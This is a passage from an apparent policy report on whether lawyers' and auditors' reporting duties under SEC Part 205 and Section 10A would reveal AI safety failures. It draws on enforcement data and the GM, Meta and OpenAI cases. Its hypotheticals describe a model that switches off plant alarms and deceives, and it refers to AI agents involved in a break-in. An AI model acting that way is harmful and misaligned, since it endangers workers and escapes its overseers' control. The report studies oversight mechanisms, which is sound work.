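A lawyer in version C can still resign. The Model Rules let a lawyer withdraw over conduct the lawyer finds repugnant, even if it is lawful, and Koniak and colleagues note that lawyers in every state may make the withdrawal public. If a general counsel suddenly left before a major release, people would ask why. In California, though, the lawyer could not tell them, and the plant's owner would still not know about the alarms.

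## How the reporting rules for lawyers have worked

Part 205 has been in force since August 2003, and the SEC appears never to have charged a lawyer with breaking it. The lack of charges doesn't prove that the rule has failed, because lawyers who obey it report in private. Studies of companies with lawyers in senior management offer some indirect evidence. A few scandals have also revealed what a company's lawyers did with safety information.

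### The enforcement record

When the rule was new, law firms wrote policies for it, set up committees and trained their younger lawyers. But in *Reflections on the Lawyer's Duty of Confidence*, Lorne (2017), a former general counsel of the SEC, counted no cases in 14 years. He suspected that many firms had let their procedures lapse, and that some lawyers with ten years' experience had never heard of the rule. This was one lawyer's impression, and he did not survey the firms.

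The number of cases was still zero in March 2022, according to Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance* (Lee, 2022). Lawyers at the firm Cadwalader gave the same count that June in a memorandum, *"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Halper, Hogan and colleagues, 2022). No case seems to have followed by December 2026.

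The agency also has less capacity than it used to. It has lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*, and its enforcement actions of all kinds fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases and want the staff to do more. Even so, the agency is unlikely to start enforcing a rule now that it has ignored for 23 years.

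The SEC came closest in 2004, when it took action against John Isselmann, the general counsel of Electro Scientific Industries, a manufacturer in Oregon. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of John E. Isselmann, Jr* (2004), the company's finance chief and its controller secretly cancelled retirement benefits for staff in Asia in 2002, which added $1 million to the quarter's results and turned a loss into a profit. The finance chief told the audit committee that lawyers had approved the decision. Isselmann was at the meeting and knew he had not reviewed it, but he didn't speak up.

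Three weeks later, the company's lawyers in Japan advised Isselmann in writing that the company could not cancel the Japanese benefits without the employees' consent. Isselmann tried to raise the subject at a meeting that day but dropped it when the finance chief objected. A member of the audit committee then asked him about the benefits before the company filed its quarterly report. Isselmann did not mention the advice, and the company filed false accounts. In March 2003 he learned that the finance chief had cancelled the benefits late one night after hearing of an accounting error. Isselmann told the company's outside lawyers the same night and the audit committee the next day, and the committee immediately began an investigation.

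The trade newsletter article *SEC Brings First "Up-The-Ladder" Case* (2004) gave the SEC's settlement with Isselmann its name, but acknowledged that the conduct came before Part 205. Instead of charging him under Part 205, the SEC accused him of causing the company to file a false report, a charge that requires no proof of intent. He settled without admitting or denying the findings.

That choice of charge may explain part of the record. When a lawyer's silence leads to a false filing, the SEC can use the simpler charge. Under Part 205, it would have to show that any prudent and competent lawyer would have had to conclude that a violation was reasonably likely, and the best evidence would usually be privileged.

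The SEC pursues lawyers who take part in fraud, but those who merely keep quiet have had much less to fear. Sudnik reported that the agency had named lawyers in more than 30 enforcement actions in the two years to September 2004. It later sued former general counsels of Apple, McAfee, Monster Worldwide and Comverse over backdated stock options, alleging that company lawyers had altered or invented records. The agency has also given lawyers credit for reporting. It said that Akin Gump, the firm that withdrew from representing TV Azteca, had acted consistently with the Section 307 rules when it took its concerns to the board.

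These counts include only charges. SEC investigations of lawyers' professional conduct are confidential, as Hill (2009) noted in *Divide and Conquer*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has opened any under Part 205 and then dropped them.

### Perino's prediction and Lee's criticism

In 2004, the law professor Michael Perino predicted that the SEC would enforce Section 307 weakly. The section's supporters wanted the SEC to police company lawyers because the state bars rarely did. Perino replied that the SEC, much like a state bar, had a limited budget, too few people and many other duties. He also thought its culture and its staff's incentives would discourage cases against lawyers.

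He still expected the rule to lead more lawyers to report wrongdoing inside their companies, even if the chance of discipline was remote. His prediction about enforcement has come true, but nobody has collected the evidence needed to test his prediction about reporting.

Lee was more critical, arguing that a rule the SEC never enforces is hardly a rule. Congress had ordered the SEC to write minimum standards for lawyers, but it had written only one.

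Lee's larger complaint was about lawyers who start with the answer managers want and then look for arguments to support it. Advice from such lawyers lets the company mislead investors and then protects the people responsible, because an executive who followed it can say he meant no deception. Some executives have tried to make the same defense by saying only that lawyers were at a meeting, without revealing what the lawyers said. Lee recalled cases in which she thought the legal advice was reckless, yet the SEC charged no individual.

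Lee's main example was a dispute over Boardwalk Pipeline, a partnership whose controlling partner had relied on a legal opinion to buy out the other investors. In 2021 a Delaware judge found that the lawyers had contrived the opinion, and awarded the investors about $700 million. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in December 2022, after Lee's speech, because the controlling partner had been entitled to rely on its lawyers. The title of The Regulatory Review's *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset* describes the result well. The case is no longer an example of a company having to pay damages after relying on bad advice, but it supports Lee's claim that bad advice can be worth buying.

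For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a legal opinion that a dangerous release breaks no law. If managers can rely on that opinion later, they have a reason to ask a lawyer who is likely to give it.

Halper and colleagues answered that regulators could not judge legal advice without reading it, which would invade privilege and might make executives reluctant to seek advice. They added that judges disagree about which facts are material, so punishing lawyers for getting it wrong would be unfair, and that ethics rules already cover most of the conduct Lee described. These are decent objections to new standards for legal advice, but they do not explain why the SEC has never enforced its current standard, which only requires lawyers to pass on evidence.

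The memorandum also suggested that the SEC may have lost the power to write more rules under Section 307, because Congress gave it 180 days, which ended on January 27, 2003. This argument looks weak because it would also cast doubt on the existing rule, Part 205, which by the memorandum's own dates became final two days after the deadline. The Supreme Court also held in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that an agency does not lose its power to act just because it misses a deadline. The SEC has adopted no further standards under the section, and Lee left the agency in 2022.

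### Few companies have a compliance committee

Few issuers have taken up Part 205's option of a qualified legal compliance committee. The SEC estimated in a 2025 Federal Register notice, *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change*, that about 346 of the 11,484 issuers under the rule, or 3 percent, have such a committee or will set one up.

The estimate is rough. The SEC looked for companies that had mentioned a committee in their filings between January 2021 and September 2024, so it would have missed any that had one but didn't mention it. The total also includes 3,254 investment companies, such as mutual funds. If none of those had a committee, the share among the other companies would still be only 4.2 percent.

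A likely reason companies don't set up the committee is that it moves a hard judgment from the lawyers to a few identifiable directors, who may not want it. Lawyers have little reason to press the directors, since nobody enforces the duty they would be handing over. Paperwork can't explain the reluctance, because the SEC assumes that a company spends two hours a year on the committee's written procedures, at a cost of about $700.

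The notice also suggests that the SEC has taken limited interest in Part 205. Federal agencies need permission from the White House budget office to require paperwork from the public. The permission for Part 205 expired in November 2021, and the SEC was only asking for it back in February 2025. The SEC does not count the reports that lawyers make inside companies, because it regards them as "usual and customary" activities that good lawyers would do anyway. That may be true, but the agency cited no evidence.

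### What the silence could mean

Lee knew only anecdotally of lawyers who had reported up, which sometimes prompted an internal investigation. If there were no cases, that could mean that nearly every lawyer obeys the rule or that nearly every lawyer has forgotten it.

Suppose lawyers come across good evidence of a violation 1,000 times a year. Companies fix 90 percent of the violations that lawyers report and none of those they don't report. Outsiders eventually discover 10 percent of the unfixed violations, and the SEC charges nobody.

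| | Most lawyers report | Few lawyers report |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that lawyers report | 900 | 100 |
| Violations that companies fix | 810 | 90 |
| Violations left unfixed | 190 | 910 |
| Unfixed violations that outsiders discover | 19 | 91 |
| Share of discovered violations in which the lawyer kept quiet | 53% | 99% |

Even if nine lawyers in ten obeyed the rule, more than half of the resulting scandals would involve a lawyer who had kept quiet. A list of such scandals is therefore weak evidence that the rule fails, because it leaves out the frauds that lawyers stopped by reporting them. But the share of silent lawyers differs a good deal between the two columns, so researchers could tell whether the rule works if they could examine a large and fair sample of corporate frauds and find out what the lawyers in each case knew and whom they told.

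The SEC could learn more by asking each issuer to state once a year how many reports its chief legal officer received, how many went on to the directors and how many led to a change, without describing any of them. An anonymous survey of securities lawyers would cost even less, and could also measure how often lawyers had seen evidence and not reported it, which companies don't know. For AI developers, a count of reports about safety would be a useful addition.

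### Studies of lawyers in senior management

Without such data, researchers have asked whether companies behave better when a lawyer has a senior post. This is only a rough test of reporting duties, since a senior lawyer may prevent wrongdoing in other ways.

Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) reported the most encouraging results in *Executive Lawyers*. In 44 percent of the corporations they studied, lawyers served as executives. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in breaches at companies that hired a lawyer as an executive with changes at companies that did not. Hiring a lawyer was associated with a 50 percent fall in compliance breaches and a 32 percent fall in what they called monitoring breaches. They also followed individual lawyers from job to job and estimated that the lawyer's identity explained about half as much of the variation in compliance, monitoring and business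 development as the chief executive's identity did.

A lawyer's effect on breaches is hard to measure because companies choose when to hire. Suppose a company averages two breaches a year, has four in a bad year and then appoints a lawyer to its top team. If it returns to its average, breaches will fall by 50 percent even if the lawyer does nothing. After a bad year, the company may also replace its auditors and tighten its controls. The method accounts for lasting differences between companies, but not for other changes made when the lawyer is hired. Researchers also cannot count breaches that stay hidden, and a skilled lawyer might be better at hiding them.

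Pay seems to matter too. Among lawyers whose pay depended heavily on the share price, the reduction in monitoring breaches was a quarter smaller. If a typical executive lawyer prevents 32 out of 100 such breaches, a lawyer with these incentives prevents about 24. Morse and colleagues did not find the same effect for compliance breaches. General counsels at AI companies often hold a lot of stock, and an unpopular report about a model could delay a release that the stock's value depends on.

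*Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) tested whether pay compromises a general counsel's judgment. According to the summary in a later study, *Does the Presence of a General Counsel in Top Management Affect Audit Effort*, companies with the general counsel in top management had lower-quality financial reporting and tolerated more aggressive accounting. The later study found that auditors put more work into such companies, as one would expect if they thought the accounts were riskier.

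Selection could also produce this result, because an ambitious company that likes to test limits has more use for a lawyer at the top. The two findings may also be compatible, because a lawyer might keep a company from breaking rules while helping it come as close as possible to breaking them. That would be bad for AI safety, because there are few rules and a company can do a lot of harm without breaking any.

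Some later work fits the more pessimistic result. *The Association Between Corporate General Counsel and Firm Credit Risk*, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog summarized in 2016, examined how bond investors view a general counsel who is expected to be both the chief executive's partner and the company's guardian. It linked the appointment to higher credit risk. *Does the presence of a general counsel in top management affect securities class action lawsuits?* cites that finding and another that such companies plan their taxes more aggressively, but describes the overall evidence as mixed.

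According to Friedman (2016), in *Can GCs Perform a Compliance Role and Act as Strategic Advisors?*, Avci and Seyhun examined 131 settlements of securities-fraud class actions from 1996 to 2014 and looked at how executives and general counsels had traded their companies' shares. They concluded that company lawyers typically do not appear to discover wrongdoing. But frauds that a lawyer stopped early would seldom lead to a class action, so the sample covers only the bottom row of the table above and leaves out most of the lawyers' successes.

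These studies all measured financial or legal trouble, not physical danger. They give some reason to think that a senior lawyer can reduce violations and that the lawyer's pay affects how hard they try, but they can't show whether Part 205 caused either effect.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags would then not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. A compensation fund financed by GM later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

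GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. He reported in May 2014 that engineers had known since the early 2000s that the cars could stall, but had classed stalling as a customer inconvenience because they did not realize it disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in 2007, and GM had a copy of the trooper's report in its files.

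GM's lawyers learned of the danger through lawsuits, when they noticed a pattern of crashes in which airbags had failed. In 2011 they asked engineers to investigate, which was more than anyone else had done, but the investigation took over two years. Meanwhile, outside lawyers defending GM warned its legal department that juries might award punitive damages. One firm wrote in 2013 that a plaintiff could accuse the company of doing essentially nothing about the problem for nine years.

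These warnings reached a committee of senior lawyers who approved settlements, but not the general counsel, Michael Millikin, who had to approve only settlements above $5 million. Valukas found that Millikin, the chief executive and the board did not learn of the defect until around the time of the recall. Because the limit applied to each settlement separately, the defect could cause a series of deaths without any settlement needing Millikin's approval. Millikin later told the Senate that he would review any proposed settlement involving a death or a serious injury.

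Valukas was working for GM's board, and his firm had represented the company before, which is reason for a little caution about his finding that the people at the top knew nothing. In 2015 GM admitted to federal prosecutors that it had concealed the defect from its regulator, and paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. The prosecutors charged no individuals. In 2017 the company paid the SEC $1 million over its accounting controls, without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The SEC found that staff had understood in the spring of 2012 that the switch was a safety problem, but GM's accountants, who had to consider the cost of a possible recall, did not hear of it until November 2013.

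GM dismissed 15 employees, including several lawyers. Part 205 probably would not have helped, because defending injury claims is not securities work. The state rules did apply, but while engineers were still investigating, the lawyers could have said they did not *know* the company was breaking the law. The directors benefited from having been told nothing. Shareholders sued them for failing to oversee safety, but a Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2015 because GM had a reporting system and nobody had used it to warn the board.

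An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. If its lawyers handle complaints about a model one at a time and escalate them only when the claims are large, the general counsel may be the last to notice that the same behaviour caused them all.

### Meta and research on young users

GM had written records of the danger, but they didn't reach the people in charge. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces the accusation that its lawyers kept some of the danger from being written down.

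The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, alleging that the company had misled the public about the harm its platforms do to young people. The District sought messages between Meta's lawyers and its researchers, and Meta claimed privilege. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court rejected the claim for certain documents under the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove parts of their findings on teenagers' mental health to limit the company's liability.

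Meta disagreed with the ruling. It said these were routine and proper conversations between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

The judge was deciding only whether the District could see the documents, which requires much less proof than winning the case. Her preliminary finding does not establish that Meta or its lawyers committed fraud. Some of the advice could still have an innocent explanation, because lawyers properly tell researchers not to write "we caused this" when the data show only a correlation.

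In separate allegations that went further, current and former employees told Congress in September 2025 that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in its virtual-reality products. Meta called this a false narrative assembled from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022, including some on the safety of young people. The allegations and the number of approvals could both be true, since a company can approve many studies and still soften the worst results.

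If the allegations are right, the information stopped earlier than it did at GM. No reporting rule can help with a finding that a researcher has learned not to record. Part 205 may make matters slightly worse, because its reporting duty depends on "evidence", so a lawyer who discourages people from creating evidence reduces how often anyone must report. This matters for AI developers because they produce the main evidence about their own models. A developer could ask its lawyers to supervise dangerous-capability tests so that communications about them are privileged. There are legitimate reasons to do this, such as getting frank advice before a lawsuit, but the test results should then also go to someone outside the legal department who has the power to stop a release.

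### OpenAI and the review of GPT-4 Turbo

In the OpenAI case, by contrast, nobody accuses the lawyers of anything. Mira Murati testified, as described earlier, that Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, told her different things about whether the legal team thought a new model could skip the deployment safety board. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, and OpenAI shared the safety board with Microsoft.

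Murati's testimony is an allegation about a private conversation, and the mismatch could have arisen in ordinary ways, for example if Altman misunderstood a lawyer or asked a different one. She testified in a trial over Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI, so the court did not have to decide who was right. OpenAI responded to that month's events in general terms in March 2024, when it summarized an outside law firm's review of Altman's brief dismissal. The firm concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so it is hard to know how closely the firm examined this episode.

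By Murati's account, the lawyers' actual opinion went no further than Kwon until she asked for it. The model went through the review only because she checked. The directors appear to have learned of the matter from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who included it in a document he sent them shortly before they dismissed Altman. There is no sign that the legal department told them. It probably had no duty to, because OpenAI was not an issuer and skipping an internal review broke no law in 2023, before SB 53 made developers' published frameworks binding.

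The episode resembles the Isselmann case, in which a finance chief told directors that lawyers had approved something they had never seen. Isselmann was in the room and could have corrected him. At OpenAI the lawyer was apparently not part of the conversation, so he had nothing to correct until a colleague asked. A safety board can guard against both problems by accepting legal opinions only in writing from the lawyer who gave them.

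## How auditors must report illegal acts, and how often they do

Since 1996, Section 10A has required auditors to report some illegal acts to the SEC if the company does not. Federal law has never required this of lawyers. But auditors can report only what they learn about, and a financial audit is not designed to find dangerous products.

### What a financial audit looks for

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sets the standards for audits of issuers and inspects the firms that perform them. Its *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* require an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Auditors test samples of transactions, compare the company's records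 with evidence from banks and customers, and question management's estimates.

The PCAOB's *Illegal Acts by Clients*, now numbered AS 2405, distinguishes between laws by how they affect the accounts. Some laws directly determine a figure in the accounts, such as tax law, which determines how much tax a company owes. Contracting rules can also determine how much revenue a company may record from a government contract. Auditors must look for violations of these laws as hard as they look for errors and fraud.

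Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, food and drugs, pollution and price-fixing, govern how a company operates. A violation usually affects the accounts only indirectly, through a possible fine or lawsuit. Auditors must ask management and the audit committee about violations and get written assurances from management. They don't have to do more unless something specific suggests a violation. AS 2405 acknowledges that an auditor may never learn of such a violation unless the company reveals it or the records show a government investigation.

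For auditors, AI safety laws normally fall into the same category as laws on workplace safety and pollution. A developer that breaks its published safety framework violates California's SB 53, but no figure in its accounts depends on whether it followed the framework. An exception could arise if a government contract made payment conditional on certain safety tests, because a developer that skipped them might have recorded revenue it had not earned.

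The distinction has a sensible basis, because auditors are trained in accounting and AS 2405 treats whether an act is illegal as normally beyond their competence. Few auditors could judge whether a model's deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. But a shareholder loses the same amount of money whichever kind of law the company broke. *A Return to Roots*, a speech published by the PCAOB, called the distinction outdated and hard to justify, and in 2023 the board proposed to abolish it.

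An auditor may come across a safety violation without looking for one. According to the PCAOB staff guide *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), auditors learn of possible violations from board minutes, letters from regulators, legal bills and news articles. They must also ask about tips and complaints, but only those about financial reporting, so they would not have to ask about an engineer's complaint that a model switches off alarms.

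### When a danger becomes a liability

A safety failure usually enters a company's accounts as a *loss contingency*, a possible loss whose outcome depends on future events. The company must record probable losses that it can estimate and describe reasonably possible ones in the notes. It generally does not have to mention remote ones.

The loss must also come from something that has already happened. A company with no fire insurance doesn't record a loss for fires it may have next year, or for injuries it may cause. So in version C, the developer has no loss to record before an accident, and probably wouldn't have one even if the chance of an accident were 60 percent instead of 2.

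Fixing the problem can affect the accounts sooner than ignoring it. If the developer withdrew the model and refunded its customers, it would have to account for the refunds, much as General Motors had to account for its recall.

A company need not disclose a claim that nobody has made yet unless someone will probably make it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company would lose. The rule is therefore least likely to require disclosure of an accident when the company has hidden its responsibility well. Suppose the model switches off an alarm, a leak injures three workers, and the plant's owner blames a faulty valve. If only the developer knows the real cause, it can argue that a claim is improbable and leave the accident out of its accounts. That argument fails once a newspaper publishes the model's logs.

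Auditors write to a company's lawyers every year to ask about lawsuits and possible claims, but a policy that the ABA adopted in 1975 limits the answers. The PCAOB reprints the policy with its standard on these letters. Under the policy, lawyers should comment on a claim that nobody has made only if the company has identified it and asked them to discuss it with the auditor. The ABA objects to general questions about possible claims, mainly to protect privilege.

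A lawyer who has read the alarming test report can therefore answer the auditor's letter honestly without mentioning the report. The auditor may assume that a lawyer who thinks the company should consider disclosing a claim will tell the company so, but management still decides whether to disclose it.

### The steps of Section 10A

Section 10A uses the same definition of an issuer as Part 205, so it applies to Anthropic's auditor but very probably not yet to OpenAI's. The U.S. Code sets out the following sequence.

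1. During an audit, the auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". The auditor must determine whether such an act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must inform the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee knows about it.
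3. The auditor must make a formal report to the board if the act has a material effect on the financial statements, neither management nor the board has ensured timely and appropriate remedial action, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation. All three conditions must hold.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
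5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign as well, but must still send the report.

For example, if the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the company doesn't, the auditor must notify the SEC by the end of Wednesday.

An auditor's reporting duties under Section 10A begin with less evidence than a lawyer's duty under Part 205, which requires credible evidence that a violation is reasonably likely. In *SEC v. Solucorp* (2002), an accountant knew that managers had backdated a licensing agreement, but told only a finance executive at a subsidiary and then approved the accounts. A federal court held that information suggesting a possible illegal act is enough to trigger Section 10A, according to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool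 Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences*. The SEC did not have to show that the accountant was reckless or meant to deceive anyone.

Section 10A also covers more kinds of illegality than Part 205. It defines an illegal act as one that violates "any law", or any rule or regulation with the force of law. A breach of SB 53 therefore counts, whereas a lawyer can doubt whether it is "similar" enough to securities fraud to count under Part 205. Nothing in Section 10A's definition limits it to American law, so a breach of the EU's AI Act could count too. The PCAOB's staff emphasize that auditors must evaluate any violation they learn of, even one that seems immaterial or affects the accounts only indirectly.

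These rules apply less clearly to something an AI agent does by itself. The definition in AS 2405, which the Center for Audit Quality (2021) quotes, covers acts attributable to the company and acts by managers or employees on its behalf. An agent is neither a manager nor an employee, so the auditor would have to ask whether the law attributes its conduct to the developer. After a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the auditor is more likely to find a violation in the developer's own conduct, since failing to contain its agents or to report an incident may itself be unlawful.

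To find out whether a violation is likely, the auditor first questions managers senior to those involved. If their answers are unsatisfactory, the auditor must consult the company's lawyers or other specialists. Under AS 2405, the company arranges any consultation with its own lawyers, who may have approved the conduct. An auditor with no legal training will find it hard to dispute the lawyers' reading of a new AI statute.

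The auditor has one strong source of leverage, because an issuer needs an audit opinion. If the issuer withholds evidence about an illegal act that could be material, the auditor should generally decline to give an opinion. An auditor can also resign over an immaterial violation if management will not deal with it.

### Where versions A and C stop

In version A, the auditor has seen test results that contradict the company's public safety statement, which is enough to start the sequence. Unless a lawyer can explain the contradiction, the auditor will probably conclude that a violation is likely. Lying to investors about safety is not clearly inconsequential, so the auditor must make sure that management and the audit committee are informed.

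The case will often end there. If the directors correct the statement, they have probably taken remedial action. Even if they refuse, the auditor makes a formal report only if the violation has a material effect on the financial statements, and a false safety statement does not necessarily make any figure in them wrong.

The auditor must then consider how much the lie could cost. The amount can be small. In an example from the PCAOB's *AI 13* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation"), a company breaks a federal rule on accounting controls, and the only possible effect on its accounts is a fine of up to $10,000.

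An AI developer could lose far more, but even Alphabet's $350 million settlement over Google+ was about 0.4 percent of its pre-tax profit for 2023. Auditors often start with 5 percent of pre-tax profit as the threshold for materiality. The same settlement would be 17.5 percent of the profit of a company that earned $2 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 would be immaterial to either company.

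Auditors must also consider more than the amount of money involved. An illegal act that costs little can be material if it might reasonably lead to a large liability or loss of revenue, for example because many customers leave. If senior managers lied about the tests, the auditor must also consider whether to believe what they say about the accounts.

That second concern gives the auditor another way to alert outsiders. An auditor that no longer trusts management may resign, and a listed company must announce the resignation within days. If the auditor had told the company that management's word was no longer reliable, the company must include that in the announcement. This resembles a lawyer's noisy withdrawal. The announcement might not mention the model, but investors and the SEC would have reason to ask questions.

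In Version C, nobody has broken a law, so Section 10A does not require the auditor to take even the first step of telling the directors, who already know about the risk. The auditor also may not warn the plant's owner, because AS 2405 treats telling outsiders as a breach of confidentiality except in a few situations, such as answering a subpoena.

One part of Section 10A also applies to lawful dangers. In every audit, the auditor must evaluate whether there is "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business for the next year. An accident could bankrupt a small developer even if it had broken no law, but a 2 percent chance of bankruptcy does not amount to substantial doubt. The evaluation protects investors against the company's failure, so it does not cover dangers to the public that the company would survive, and a company as rich as Alphabet could probably survive an accident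 that killed 500 people.

### Few reports reach the SEC

Auditors and companies have made very few reports to the SEC under Section 10A. They had made six by December 14, 1999, according to a summary of *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO's second review, *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), found that the total had reached 29 by May 15, 2003. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for Extension of Rule 10A-1* gives figures for some individual years.

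| Period | Reports to the SEC | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to December 1999 | 6 | 1.5 |
| December 1999 to May 2003 | 23 | 6.7 |
| 2001 (the highest year up to 2007) | 10 | 10 |
| 2006 | 4 | 4 |
| 2007 | 2 | 2 |

The SEC's 2025 *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years. The SEC's figures for Part 205 suggest there are roughly 8,200 issuers apart from investment companies, which would mean about one report a year for every 1,650 companies.

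This average is a poor guide to recent years. The SEC gave the same figure in 2018, when the requirement was 22 years old. Because it rounded both times, it could have received as few as 10 reports or as many as 60 in the seven years in between. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) confirms only that the agency receives fewer than ten reports a year.

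The reports that did arrive were useful. Of the 29 companies named by May 2003, the SEC was actively investigating ten and had brought actions against eight. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some because the company had gone out of business or had very few assets, and others because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. The illegal acts that the GAO described all concerned accounting or disclosure, such as recording revenue improperly, and none concerned product safety.

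A Section 10A notice about AI safety would go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, which passes these notices to the enforcement staff. The notices are confidential, though the SEC can share them with other law enforcement agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services might therefore hear nothing unless someone at the SEC realized that the violation concerned public safety.

### Why the number is so low

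The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main national body, told the GAO that when auditors raise an illegal act, managers or directors usually deal with it promptly, so the conditions for a formal report are not met. The SEC's staff accepted that this happens, but suggested that some auditors might also be deciding that reports are not required. The AICPA disagreed with that suggestion.

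Some evidence supports the SEC's explanation. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts under Section 10A, and six had settled. In five of the settlements the auditors agreed to suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid penalties. The seventh action, filed in January 2003, was probably the case against KPMG over its audits of Xerox, which KPMG settled in 2005 for more than $22 million.

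The SEC was also finding far more accounting problems than auditors were reporting. About 23 percent of the roughly 600 enforcement cases it handled in its latest fiscal year, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Auditors and companies had made only 29 reports in more than seven years. But this comparison overstates how often auditors failed to make required reports, because many of those cases must have involved frauds that the auditor never noticed or violations too small for a formal report.

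The SEC's own search for missing reports was inconclusive. By early 2000 its staff had identified seven more cases in which an auditor might have had to report. They decided that four did not appear to involve an illegal act requiring a report, and were still pursuing the other three.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A director who knows that a formal report would reach the SEC within two business days has a strong reason to fix the problem first. The SEC argues that Section 10A gives auditors leverage in this way. An auditor also has a reason to decide that a violation is immaterial, because it could lose a paying client by making a formal report.

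The PCAOB could test these explanations better than the SEC, because its inspectors already read audit firms' working papers. They could count how often auditors told an audit committee about a likely illegal act and how often the company fixed it. Where the company didn't, they could record how the auditor justified going no further. Doing this for a sample of a few hundred audits would provide more information than counting letters to the SEC for another 20 years.

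### How often auditors uncover fraud

Many illegal acts go unreported because auditors do not discover them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited auditors with about 10 percent of detections, the SEC with 7 percent, employees with 17 percent, and journalists and industry regulators with about 13 percent each.

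Because Dyck and colleagues found the frauds mainly through shareholder lawsuits, the sample probably leaves out many that auditors stopped early.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books carefully. Journalists and investors were watching these companies too. Dyck and colleagues reached their estimate by comparing the frauds that came out at Andersen's former clients with those that came out at other companies. They assumed that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which they checked but could not prove.

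The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, found an even smaller role for outside auditors. Its *Report to the Nations* for 2024 covers 1,921 cases from around the world. External audits uncovered 3 percent of them and tips uncovered 43 percent, with more than half of the tips coming from employees. Over four-fifths of the organizations had their accounts audited, so a shortage of audits does not explain the difference.

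This figure is a harsh measure of auditors because most of the cases were thefts by staff, and the median loss was $145,000. An auditor of a large company has little reason to look for a loss that small. The 10 percent figure from the study of large companies is a better guide to frauds that matter to investors.

The share is probably lower still for AI safety failures. A competent auditor may notice a false sale because it leaves an invoice that no customer will pay, but a model that switches off alarms in a simulation leaves no trace in the accounts. The engineers who ran the test already know what happened, so encouraging them to speak looks like a much more promising way to learn of safety failures early than asking auditors to look harder.

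### Weaker enforcement since 2025

Auditors now also have less reason to fear punishment for staying silent, because enforcement against them fell in 2025. The PCAOB had imposed a record total of more than $35 million in penalties in 2024, but most of that came from a single $25 million fine against KPMG's Dutch firm over cheating on training exams.

In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC appointed a new chair and several new members in early 2026. The SEC's own enforcement staff is depleted, so it is poorly placed to make up for a less active PCAOB.

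Regulators with fewer staff are likely to catch fewer auditors who stay silent about an illegal act. These auditors are already hard to catch, because the evidence is in confidential working papers and the client doesn't want to complain. There is still a reasonable argument for bringing fewer cases of other kinds. Critics of the PCAOB under Williams complained that it fined firms for paperwork errors that had harmed no investor, and dropping such cases would not weaken Section 10A.

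Investors can still sue audit firms, whatever the SEC's budget is. They sue when a share price falls and the accounts turn out to be wrong, as happened after Enron. A safety violation that never affects the accounts gives them no such claim, so an auditor who ignored it would have little to fear from investors either.

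## Wider auditor duties that reach public safety

Under Section 10A, an American auditor reports an illegal act to the SEC only if it materially affects the accounts and the company fails to deal with it. Under the accounting profession's international ethics code and some British and EU laws, the duty to report also depends on whether the public could be hurt, or whether a regulator would want to know. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed widening the American duty but never adopted the proposal.

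### The international ethics code

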